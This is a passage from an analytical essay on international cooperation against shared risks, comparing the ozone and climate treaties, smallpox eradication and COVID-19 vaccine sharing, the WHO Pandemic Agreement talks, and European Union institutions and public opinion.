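A state that leaves a treaty is still bound by customary law, which matters because the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden rejoined a few months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also announced that the country would leave the underlying 1992 convention. The agreement gives its other members no trade measures to use in response. The United States, which had the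 most to gain from a CFC treaty and pressed others to sign it, is now the most prominent country outside the Paris Agreement.

The remaining members met in Antalya in November 2026 for COP31, their annual conference. They agreed on 36 agenda items, including climate finance and adaptation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But two days after the scheduled end, they gave up on the main political text, the Antalya Pact, because they could not agree on what to write about fossil fuels.

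Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the need to "transition away from fossil fuels". They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries. They report that many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. One could as easily blame the governments that refused to repeat a phrase every party had accepted in Dubai in 2023. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, describes wider disagreements about money, fairness and responsibility for past emissions. Countries also failed to agree on the work programme for cutting emissions and on what future pledges should contain.

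### Four explanations

The most obvious explanation is cost. In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the American estimates for the two treaties. For Kyoto he used figures by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who estimated that the treaty would cost the United States 325 billion dollars and bring it 12 billion in benefits, even if everyone complied. If the United States had acted alone, its benefit would have been close to zero. On these estimates, a selfish and well-informed government would sign the ozone treaty and refuse the climate treaty.

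However, policy itself helped lower the costs. CFC substitutes became cheap partly because the Montreal Protocol guaranteed a market for them, and subsidies in Germany and China did much the same for solar panels. Estimates of climate damage have also risen. In 2024 the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig calculated that warming would do so much harm that the United States would gain by cutting its emissions even if no other country did. Their estimate is far above most others and may be too high. But if it is even roughly right, the United States would benefit from acting alone on the climate, as was true of the ozone layer. The American government has nevertheless chosen to leave the Paris Agreement, so cost explains Kyoto's failure better than it explains recent American policy.

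The main difference between the two cases is that governments could deal with a few CFC producers and leave everyone else's daily life nearly unchanged. Fossil fuels run cars, boilers, steelworks and power stations, which all need different replacements. The number of parties involved separates the cases less clearly than it seems to. A few chemical companies made CFCs, while greenhouse gases involve, in Chakrabarty's terms, a whole species, but CFCs also had hundreds of millions of users. And although China, the United States, India, the European Union and Russia together produce about three fifths of the world's greenhouse gases, their small number has not been enough for them to settle the matter.

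Organised interests explain more of the difference between the two cases. American CFC makers fought regulation for a decade after 1974. They began to support international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise impose limits that their European rivals didn't face. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, and the company could expect to sell the substitutes. A coal company has no similar substitute to sell, and oil is the main source of income for some of the governments that take part in the negotiations. In 2025 these governments helped prevent agreement even on a summary of a UN scientific report on the environment. AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025) describes this as part of a growing trend in talks that require consensus.

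Even the parts of the ozone treaty that have worked badly support this explanation. Farmers used methyl bromide, another ozone-destroying chemical, to kill pests in the soil. California strawberry growers had no substitute they liked as much, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for years after the 2005 ban. The exemption for chemicals used as raw materials has also survived because manufacturers still need them.

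Governments also disagreed over how rich and poor countries should share the burden of protecting the ozone layer. But rich countries made most of the CFCs and, because skin cancer mainly affects light-skinned people, could also expect much of the harm. They were paying for their own protection, and bringing in poor countries cost them little. The Multilateral Fund's new budget is about 230 million dollars a year. At the 2024 climate conference, rich countries promised to lead in raising 300 billion a year by 2035, about 1,300 times as much, and many developing countries called that inadequate. Many of the countries that will suffer most from climate change have emitted least, so rich countries have less reason to spend their money. This explains the quarrels over finance well, but not why Saudi Arabia, which is rich, resists language on fossil fuels, or why many poor island states want it.

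Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, help to weigh these explanations. They do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate. In 2016, in Kigali, governments put them under the Montreal Protocol rather than the climate treaties. HFCs therefore pose the same danger as carbon dioxide, to the same people, but involve the same industry and treaty as the ozone case.

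The results also resemble those of the ozone case. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and global production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). American companies that made the replacements lobbied for the amendment, and the Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The Ozone Secretariat noted that 25 parties had not ratified it as of July 2026, but its limits on trade with countries that have not joined do not begin until 2033. The ozone treaty may have done more for the climate than any climate treaty so far. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, cites estimates that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, and that the Kigali Amendment will avert a further 0.3 to 0.5°C.

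Kigali would cost less than Kyoto and industry wanted it, so senators could vote for it without caring more about the climate. The case doesn't show whether low cost or industry support mattered more, because HFCs are both cheap and profitable to replace. It is still evidence against attributing the failure over carbon dioxide to a general inability to care about a distant and invisible danger. It also suggests that countries can reach agreement despite unequal harm when compensating poorer countries costs little.

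A climate treaty might borrow the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. The European Union now charges importers of steel, cement and several other goods for the emissions from producing them. This protects European producers who pay for their own emissions, and it gives other countries a reason to tax carbon at home. But the EU introduced its charge alone, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on their trade limits together and soon added a fund. Developing countries complained about the EU's charge in Antalya. Limits that covered most goods would exert more pressure, but they would cost the members more, and in the example above they would need a large initial membership to succeed.

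### Beck and the world's cities

Near the end of his life, Beck looked for communities of danger below the level of governments. *Living in and Coping with World Risk Society* (Beck, 2012), a lecture he gave in Moscow, starts from Benedict Anderson's account of nations as "imagined communities". Most members of a nation never meet, but they know they are living through the same events. Beck asked whether people threatened by climate change could come to imagine themselves as a community in the same way, across borders. He and his team chose to study this in big cities and the connections between them.

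World cities seemed promising to Beck because people there experience global risks in daily life, as floods, heat and bad air, and argue about them with a mayor they can vote out. He expected his communities of risk to include conflicts over who caused the danger and who will pay. He also no longer relied much on solidarity, and in the lecture he recommended a "cosmopolitical realpolitik", in which governments pursue their own interests in ways that take account of other people's. The American negotiators in Montreal did something close to that, and Barrett could agree with most of Beck's recommendation.

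Beck's group used a European research grant to begin case studies, several of them in East Asia, but he died on 1 January 2015, before the project was finished, and it left a research programme more than a result. Cities certainly do cooperate. Nearly a hundred large cities belong to C40, a network started by London's mayor in 2005, and copy one another's policies through it. Tokyo has limited emissions from its largest buildings since 2010. Those emissions fell by about a quarter in the first five years, partly because of power shortages after the Fukushima accident. When Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, hundreds of American mayors declared that their cities would keep to its goals.

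A city is already a political subject, with a council, a budget and the power to enforce its decisions, and the C40 network adds channels between such subjects. Its existence is not evidence that residents of Tokyo feel bound to residents of Lagos, and most residents of both cities have probably never heard of it. Beck may have been right that people experience the danger most directly in cities, but most mayors do not control the power stations that supply their cities, and national governments and energy companies still largely make the decisions about coal and gas.

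### Did either outcome depend on a global political subject?

A few governments with strong reasons of their own decided to save the ozone layer, after scientists had alarmed the public in some rich countries and chemical companies had found other products to sell. These governments then made it cheaper for others to join than to stay out. Nearly every state eventually joined and everyone benefited, but the world's people never formed a common will on the subject.

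The lack of a global political subject therefore cannot explain why efforts to protect the climate have gone worse than efforts to protect the ozone layer, because neither had one. The climate lacks the set of interests that made such a subject unnecessary for the ozone layer. Bargaining between governments has produced at most a third of the necessary emissions cuts, and a global political subject might help now. Most people in most countries tell pollsters that they want stronger climate policy, and a body that could act on this would not have to wait for every oil exporter to agree. But it would have to decide who pays, and the world's people may be as divided on that as their governments are. It would also need some power over the states it outvoted.

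A much smaller change would be to let the climate convention's existing members vote. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its timetables by a two-thirds majority. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide almost everything by consensus. Decision-making was on the agenda in Antalya, but they could not reach a consensus on it.

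## Pandemics

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, can make decisions by vote, without consensus. In 1966 they approved the first budget for a worldwide campaign against smallpox by a margin of two votes, as Barrett recounts in *Global Disease Eradication*. In 1980 they declared smallpox eradicated. Nobody has eradicated another human disease since, and when COVID-19 appeared in 2019, WHO could do little more than advise.

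### Why one country is enough

An infectious disease dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose one case of polio infects six people in a population where nobody is immune. If half the people are immune, it infects three. If five sixths (83 percent) are immune, it infects one, and any further vaccination makes the disease dwindle. Epidemiologists write this threshold as 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Measles is more than twice as infectious as polio, so its threshold is above 90 percent.

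A high average vaccination rate worldwide is not enough to eradicate a disease. Imagine 100 countries of equal size, of which 99 have vaccinated 90 percent of their people against polio and the last has vaccinated half. The average is 89.6 percent, which is above the threshold, but each case in the last country still infects three other people, and travellers carry the virus abroad. Until that changes, the other 99 countries have to keep vaccinating. Economists call eradication a weakest-link problem because the result depends on whoever does least. *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases* (Barrett, 2004) suggested that the weakest link for polio at the time was a single Nigerian state, Kano, where officials had suspended vaccination amid rumours that the vaccine made girls infertile. Polio spread from northern Nigeria to about twenty countries.

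Monaco and Montenegro could stay out of a climate treaty without making any difference, as a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* points out, but polio has to disappear from every country. This changes what a government gains by staying out. Suppose that each of 100 countries can again make an effort that costs it 3.5, as in the free-riding example, but that each now gets 100 if all of them make the effort and nothing if even one does not. Leaving the universal climate treaty raised a country's payoff from 96.5 to 99, whereas leaving the universal vaccination campaign lowers it from 96.5 to 0, so no country leaves. But a government that expects some other country to fail would be wasting its 3.5 by taking part, and if all governments expect this, none will start. They need assurance that the others will finish more than they need penalties.

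Real diseases fall somewhere in between, because when a country vaccinates, its neighbours gain a little from receiving fewer infected travellers. Barrett shows that this can prevent eradication. As other countries eliminate the disease, the last one runs a smaller risk of importing it, and it considers only its own benefit from eliminating the disease. If it would gain 2, because its strain is mild and it has more urgent problems, it will not spend 3.5, and the other 99 countries will each lose 100 for lack of a payment of 1.5. According to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, Ethiopia was in roughly this position during the smallpox campaign, because famine was a much bigger problem there than a mild form of smallpox. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* treats a lack of assurance and a reluctant last country as the two most likely obstacles.

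### Smallpox, 1967 to 1980

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, that the world eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home, but cases kept arriving from abroad. Progress was slow until 1967, when WHO began a more intensive campaign under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million.

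The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine, while the United States sent money and epidemiologists, particularly to West and Central Africa. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* lists the superpowers' backing among the reasons the campaign succeeded. They gave it during the Vietnam War, which fits Sears's theory of when claims made for humanity fail, because neither side had to give up an advantage over the other and Soviet vaccine in India did not threaten the United States.

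WHO first planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in every country affected by smallpox. In December 1966, the American doctor William Foege faced an outbreak in eastern Nigeria with too little vaccine for that. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, vaccinated the people around each patient, and then vaccinated in the markets and villages where he expected the virus to spread next. The outbreak ended with less than half of the region's population vaccinated. This method, surveillance followed by ring vaccination, suited smallpox unusually well. Patients had an unmistakable rash and were hardly infectious before it appeared, vaccination still protected people a few days after exposure, and no animal carried the virus. Eradication depended on the countries least able to achieve it, and the method helped poor countries because they no longer had to reach nearly everybody.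 In India, more than 100,000 health workers went from house to house looking for cases, and the government offered rewards to people who reported one.

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

The smallpox eradication campaign cost about 300 million dollars, and the affected countries paid roughly two thirds of it. The United States alone had been spending about 150 million a year on vaccination and border checks to keep the disease out. Barrett puts the benefit-cost ratio at about 90 to 1, yet he quotes Henderson's recollection that all donors together gave less than 200,000 dollars a year in cash during the first seven years. Doubts after an earlier malaria campaign failed partly explain this, but contributions stayed small even after smallpox had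 begun to disappear. Eradication was a weakest-link task because it required every country to eliminate the disease, but the money could come from any donor, so each could leave the others to pay.

### What governments had to report in 2020

The world's protection against a new disease depends on the place where it first infects people. Doctors there have to notice it, and their government has to tell other countries. The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, required governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might be an international emergency. Governments also had to answer WHO's questions about reports from other sources and maintain the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect outbreaks. WHO's director-general could declare an emergency and recommend measures, but governments did not have to follow the recommendations. WHO could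 not send investigators into a country without its permission or penalise it for failing to report an outbreak.

On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission about a cluster of pneumonia cases. They asked the Chinese government about it the next day, and it replied on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had already sequenced the virus, but other countries first saw its genome on 11 January, after the virologist Zhang Yongzhen let an Australian colleague post it online without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the following day. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen. Many of them then closed their borders against WHO's advice. When WHO's investigators reached Wuhan a year later, Chinese officials refused to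 hand over raw data on the earliest patients.

The Regulations also gave countries little incentive to report outbreaks. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa quickly warned the world about the Omicron variant, and dozens of governments responded by banning flights from the region. The bans kept tourists away from the countries that had given a warning everyone could use.

### COVAX and the direct purchases

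Vaccines posed a different problem, because a dose given in Toronto cannot also be given in Accra. In 2020 WHO, the vaccine-buying alliance Gavi and the research fund CEPI set up COVAX, a pool through which rich and poor countries would buy vaccines together. They would spread the risk of failure across many candidate vaccines and share the doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20 percent of its people. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

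Many rich countries supported COVAX, the international vaccine pool, but also bought directly from manufacturers. By early 2021 countries with about a sixth of the world's population had reserved more than half of the doses on order, and Canada had secured enough to vaccinate its people several times over. COVAX raised its money later and so was further back in the queue. Its first shipment reached Ghana eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and in the spring of 2021 the Indian government held back exports to deal with a severe wave of infections at home. By the end of that year COVAX had delivered a little under half of its target of 2 billion doses. About three quarters of people in rich countries had by then received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX came close to its target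 only by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year. They calculated that vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if every country had reached the 20 percent vaccination target.

Rich countries defend their early orders by saying that the money paid for factories and trials before anyone knew which vaccines would work, which meant more doses for everybody later. That is partly true, but it does not justify ordering several times as much as they needed. Campaigners for COVAX answered with the slogan that nobody is safe until everyone is safe. This was true of smallpox but much less true of COVID-19, which no vaccination campaign was going to eradicate because immunity faded and animals carried the virus. New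 variants could arise anywhere, but a rich country could still prevent most deaths among its own people by vaccinating them first.

### Samples in return for vaccines

Governments responded with two reforms. In June 2024 they amended the Regulations to add an alarm level above the existing one, called a "pandemic emergency". WHO (2025) defines this as an outbreak that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so, and that requires coordinated international action. The amendments also set up a financing mechanism and a committee of member states to help with implementation, but they did not add penalties.

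The second reform was a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none against, and 11 abstained, according to the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists. WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) reports that the full Assembly then adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025.

The Pandemic Agreement's main bargain goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories. An Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia could not expect to afford. Governments settled the dispute for influenza in 2011, and Article 12 of the agreement would extend the arrangement to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would make about 20 percent of its current production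 of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute them according to need. The agreement's text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), leaves an annex to define who counts as a participating manufacturer, which pathogens the system covers and what the contracts must contain.

The negotiators postponed the annex because they could not settle it in three years of talks. The United States and the European Union wanted strong duties to monitor for outbreaks, while African governments objected that these were expensive and unfair. GHTC's *Pandemic Agreement Briefer* (2025) identifies the balance between such duties and the sharing of samples and vaccines as the central issue in the deadlock. Postponing the annex let governments adopt the rest of the treaty while COVID-19 was still a recent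 memory. But they also agreed that no country could sign the treaty until the Assembly had adopted the annex, so rich countries could not secure the surveillance duties without also settling the terms for sharing vaccines.

In the remaining dispute, as in the one over the Baruch plan, one side has to give first. A country hands over its samples in the first days of an outbreak and can expect vaccines months later at best. African governments therefore want companies to sign binding contracts before getting access. Algeria, speaking for them in November 2026, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience", as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Under their proposal, the countries or regions that supplied samples and data would keep control of them. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases,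 with different conditions for different users. According to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the EU and other industrialised countries object to contracts that apply in full from the earliest research, because they fear these would slow the work, burden small companies and drive users to other sources.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for an organisation that campaigns for access to medicines, doubts that samples give their owners much leverage. Companies can often get the same virus elsewhere, and it may be impossible to prove whose sequence they used. He would impose the duty to share when a company applies for permission to sell its product. COVID-19 supports his doubts, since companies began designing vaccines from a sequence on a public website. Pakistan's delegate replied in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same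 as timely, lawful and traceable access. That distinction may matter to a company's lawyers, but probably less in an emergency. The weakness of Love's alternative is that it relies on the governments with the biggest markets, several of which were first in the queue for vaccines in 2020. Either system would fail if a government blocked exports of doses, as India did.

The annex was due in May 2026, but the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). A ninth round in November ended with reports of considerable progress but no agreement, and three more are planned before the Assembly meets in May 2027, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The treaty needs 60 ratifications to take effect and has none,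 because countries cannot sign it yet.

### The sovereignty objection

Opponents say the WHO pandemic agreement would let unelected officials in Geneva overrule national governments. Italy abstained from the 2025 vote on it, citing sovereignty, and the United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations as a threat to its right to make its own health policy. The worry had some basis in an early proposal to delete the word "non-binding" from the regulations' definition of WHO recommendations, but the governments that negotiated the final amendments kept the word.

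Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement gives WHO authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to require it to close its borders, order lockdowns or make vaccination compulsory. A committee will review whether countries carry out their duties, but it must be "non-punitive". Disputes go to arbitration only if the countries involved agree, and a country can leave on one year's notice once it has been a member for two years.

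This refutes the claim that WHO could impose a lockdown. It does not answer the narrower objection that the director-general would decide when a pandemic emergency exists, and that this decision would activate the contracts for a fifth of production. But companies would have signed those contracts in advance, and there would be no bargain without some such commitment. The stronger criticism is that the provisions that protect Italy from WHO also protect a government that hides an outbreak.

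### WHO without the United States

Donald Trump ordered the United States out of WHO on his first day back in office and ended its part in the negotiations. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. WHO had to cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, from 5.3 to 4.2 billion dollars, and has lost 2,371 of its 9,401 staff, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. China promised an extra 500 million dollars over five years, but seventeen months later 林 found no record of any payment. China now owes the largest compulsory contribution, though its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

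The American government still pays for some global health work. In July 2026 it released 600 million dollars for Gavi while cutting WHO off from the alliance, as Dominican Republic Post's *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (2026) reports. A donor can buy vaccines this way, but surveillance suffers more, because an outbreak may begin in a country that no donor has chosen. The withdrawal also weakens the treaty's bargain, because an American manufacturer could still sign a contract with WHO, but its government would have no duty under the treaty to let the doses leave the country.

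### Cooperation and competition at once

COVID-19 was far easier to notice than the pesticides Beck wrote about. Everyone knew about it, and almost everyone feared it at the same time. If shared risk forces governments to cooperate, as Beck expected, it should have done so in 2020.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the same governments often both cooperated and competed. Countries that paid into COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme, also bought doses ahead of it. Public fear gave them reasons to do both, because frightened voters might approve of helping other countries but wanted their own parents vaccinated first. Governments cooperated more when they could not protect their people separately. The only alternative to eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate and check travellers indefinitely, so even the United States and the Soviet Union worked together. With COVID-19, a rich government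 could get most of the protection it wanted by buying vaccines early.

Surveillance is closer to smallpox, because no country can buy early warning of an outbreak that its discoverers keep secret. That gives rich governments a selfish reason to finish the annex. WHO's director-general, quoted by Cullinan, said that heads of state called for its completion at the United Nations in the autumn of 2026. Their governments instruct the negotiators, who have not finished it.

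## The European Union: common institutions without a single people

In the pandemic talks, the European Union negotiates on behalf of 27 countries. Its members still have their own governments, armies and languages, but they have given common institutions more power than any other group of states has. The Union is therefore the best available test of whether states can build an authority over themselves that their citizens accept.

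### How governments get outvoted

The European Commission, the Union's executive body, proposes laws. Most of them need the approval of both the European Parliament, which citizens have elected directly since 1979, and the Council, where national ministers sit. In most fields the Council can decide by a majority of at least 15 countries with at least 65 percent of the Union's 450 million people. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population, but they cannot block a law unless a fourth country joins them. Decisions on taxes, foreign policy, defence and treaty changes still require unanimity.

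In the 1960s the Court of Justice in Luxembourg held that European law binds national courts directly and overrides national laws that conflict with it. A Spanish company that breaks a European rule therefore loses in a Spanish court, and Spanish officials enforce the judgment as they would any other. If a government refuses to comply, the Court of Justice can fine it. In 2021 it fined Poland a million euros a day over a disciplinary body for judges, and the European Commission deducted the money from its payments to Poland.

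Outvoting a government does not always make it comply, however. In September 2015 ministers decided to move 120,000 asylum seekers, mainly out of Italy and Greece, to other member countries. Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost, but Hungary still took nobody. Under this scheme and a smaller one, governments promised to relocate 160,000 people but relocated about 35,000.

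### The no-demos thesis

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court (1993), had already considered why anyone should accept a decision made by a European majority. It upheld the Maastricht Treaty, which created the Union and prepared the way for a common currency. But it accepted the Union only as an association of sovereign states, since there was no "one sovereign European people" on which to found a European state. Democratic legitimacy therefore had to come mainly from the national peoples through their own parliaments. The German parliament, the Bundestag, had to keep substantial powers, and German authorities were not to apply European acts that went beyond what Germany had agreed to.

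In *The State "über alles"*, the legal scholar Weiler (1995) sets out the theory behind this judgment, which he calls the no-demos thesis. It holds that voters accept defeat only by a majority of their own people. A people is united by a sense of shared destiny, which grows out of a common language, history and culture. Weiler asks readers to imagine that Germany annexed Denmark and gave the Danes full representation in the Bundestag. The Danes would be horrified, and not simply because they would always be a minority, since the German Greens may always be one too. On the no-demos view, a European parliament with real power would put every nation in the Danes' position. The German court accepted that a European people might emerge one day, but other supporters of the thesis think this will not happen and should not.

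Weiler rejects the idea that only a nation can be a demos, though he does not want a European nation either. Germany and Italy became states before all their inhabitants thought of themselves as Germans or Italians, and states have often created nations by imposing a language and a version of history. National ministers make laws in Brussels, where their own parliaments can hardly control them, and voters cannot remove the people who govern Europe. Weiler thinks a stronger European Parliament would help, but on the no-demos view it could have no legitimacy.

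Weiler proposes separating citizenship from nationality. A woman could belong to the German people through language and upbringing, and to a European demos through a commitment to shared civic values. In certain areas she would accept the decisions of her fellow Europeans without feeling they were her compatriots. He admits this depends on people coming to see themselves this way, and he does not claim that they already do.

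The European Union may not need a single European people. Flanagan proposes in *Deflating the Problem of Democratic Deficit* that a people authors its laws if they result from a procedure that most of its members support, even when those members dislike the outcome. Several peoples can then author the same European law, each through its own constitution. This fits Britain's departure well, since a majority there voted in 2016 to stop using the procedure. But the common authority then depends on continued support in every member country, and people who support the procedure may still be unwilling to pay for people in another country.

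### Habermas on solidarity among strangers

The German philosopher Habermas, in *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, tries to explain where such willingness could come from. He argues that democracy and national feeling produced each other. Through newspapers, military service, national histories and competing parties, people who had been loyal to a region or a dynasty came to feel responsible for millions of compatriots they would never meet. Habermas calls this "solidarity among strangers", and he sees no reason why it should stop at national borders.

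To extend it, Europeans would need associations and movements that work across borders, a shared political culture, and a European public sphere. Habermas thinks this public sphere could exist without a common newspaper or a single language if national media reported on one another's controversies, so that Poles and Portuguese were arguing about the same questions at the same time.

When Habermas wrote this in 2001, he hoped that a debate and referendum on a European constitution would set the process in motion. Governments signed a constitutional treaty in 2004, but French and Dutch voters rejected it the following year. Most of its contents survived in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009 and on which only Ireland held a referendum. Europe never held the single vote that might have tested his theory. Europeans have had more practice debating a common issue during emergencies.

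### Chernobyl, 1986

On 28 April 1986, two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, a worker set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish power plant, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. The European Community, the Union's predecessor, had twelve members and a treaty on atomic energy, but no common limits for radioactivity in food. West Germany's federal advisers recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse set its limit at 20. French officials told the public there was nothing to worry about.

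On 12 May the Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and several nearby countries. At the end of the month it set common limits for radioactive caesium in imported food. In 1987 governments also agreed to warn one another quickly of any future accident, and they let the Commission impose food limits as soon as one happened. West Germany had wanted stricter limits than France and Britain did. The European Parliament sued the Council over its procedure and lost, but the case established Parliament's right to go to court to defend its own powers.

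These were small powers, and governments accepted them largely because they already had a common market, in which no country could easily keep out contaminated food without blocking trade with its partners. Governments kept control of their own reactors. The first common law on nuclear plant safety dates from 2009, and each country still decides whether to have nuclear plants. The Community had no authority over the Soviet reactors.

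### The euro crisis and German power

By 2010, sixteen member states shared a currency. The treaties forbade them to take over one another's debts. But when Greece could no longer borrow affordably, the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund lent it 110 billion euros, because a default would also have endangered banks in France and Germany. In 2012 the euro countries opened a permanent rescue fund that could lend up to 500 billion euros. Governments that borrowed had to cut spending and accept outside supervision in return.

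In his 2012 Moscow lecture, Beck concluded that fear of a common catastrophe during the crisis had shifted power to Germany. The countries that financed the rescue set the terms, and the debtors had to accept them. Countries outside the euro, such as Britain, could only watch, and even France followed Germany because it was worried about its credit rating. Beck thought governments were suspending the basic rules of European democracy. He also saw a chance to create new institutions, such as a banking union or jointly issued bonds.

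Events in Greece soon supported the first half of his argument. In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms, and eight days later their government accepted similar ones. Germany held about 27 percent of the votes in the rescue fund, enough to block any large loan. The German constitutional court, which held that legitimacy must come from national parliaments, also required the Bundestag to approve major commitments. This gave German voters a veto over the rescue, while the Greek parliament could do little except accept the conditions.

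Beck's account fits the European Central Bank less well. In 2012 the bank announced it was ready to buy unlimited amounts of troubled countries' bonds. The head of Germany's central bank voted against this and lost. Those countries' borrowing costs fell, although the bank never had to use the programme. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has also supervised the largest banks in the euro area. Germany dominated where governments were lending their own taxpayers' money, but it could be outvoted in an institution that had its own powers.

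The crisis also gave Europeans something like the shared debate Habermas wanted, since newspapers across the continent covered Greek pensions and German politics. Much of the debate was hostile, as when the German tabloid *Bild* advised the Greeks in 2010 to sell their islands.

### COVID-19

When the pandemic began, member states again acted separately. In March 2020 France and Germany restricted exports of masks, Italy's partners at first did not answer its appeal for supplies, and governments closed borders within the Union. Health policy was and still is mainly a national responsibility.

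In June, however, all 27 governments let the Commission buy vaccines on their behalf and promised not to negotiate separately with the same companies. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had started to negotiate as a group but gave this up. By late 2021 the Commission had signed contracts worth 71 billion euros for up to 4.6 billion doses, about ten for each inhabitant. Each country could claim a share in proportion to its population, so Bulgaria did not have to wait until Germany had finished. Hungary also bought Russian and Chinese vaccines. Many people blamed the Commission when Britain vaccinated much faster in early 2021, but the Union soon caught up.

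A month after the vaccine decision, the Union's leaders agreed to borrow 750 billion euros together, about 5 percent of the Union's annual output, and to give 390 billion of it to member countries as grants. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden had opposed the plan and got the grants reduced from 500 billion. Hungary and Poland then held up the plan for weeks because it came with a condition that countries could lose money for undermining the rule of law.

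Germany had refused to borrow jointly during the euro crisis. It changed its mind partly because its exporters needed customers in Italy and Spain, and partly because few people could blame Italians for a virus the way Greeks had been blamed for their debts. Governments called the borrowing exceptional, but they have since agreed to more large common loans. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) lists loans of up to 150 billion euros for members' defence spending, adopted in May 2025, and 90 billion for Ukraine, agreed that December.

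### Do Europeans feel European?

For that survey, interviewers questioned people in all 27 countries in March and April 2026. Three quarters said they felt they were citizens of the Union, up from about six in ten in 2010, when the question was first asked, and equal to the highest figure recorded. Trust in the Union has changed much more. It fell from 57 percent in 2007 to 31 percent in the worst years of the euro crisis and is now 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for national governments. Support for a common defence policy is 81 percent, the highest in two decades. Support for the euro is 74 percent, although majorities in Czechia, Denmark, Poland and Sweden, which have kept their own currencies, oppose it.

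Feeling like an EU citizen commits people to little, especially when they all legally are EU citizens. Yet only 29 percent of respondents to Eurobarometer (2026) definitely felt that way, and another 46 percent did "to some extent". This resembles Beck and Levy's (2013) expectation in *Cosmopolitanized Nations* that shared risks would change national loyalties without replacing them.

It is also easy to agree that EU countries should unite more against global threats, as 89 percent did in a European Parliament survey cited by EUCLIME (2026), a university project in Warsaw. In a later survey for the Parliament that mentioned the cost, 64 percent wanted the Union to become more independent in areas such as energy and defence even if this required extra public spending, while 29 percent preferred to limit the spending (The Brussels Times, *EU public urges independence in energy and defence despite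 higher costs*, 2026). Neither question measured whether people would accept a decision that their own country had voted against.

Greece and Portugal both needed rescue loans in the euro crisis. In the 2026 survey, only 36 percent of Greeks trusted the Union, compared with 79 percent of Portuguese, the highest share in any country. Greece had a much deeper slump and spent eight years under its creditors' programmes, while Portugal spent three. Harsh terms evidently do not turn a people against common institutions forever, but how long the terms last and whether life improves afterwards may matter.

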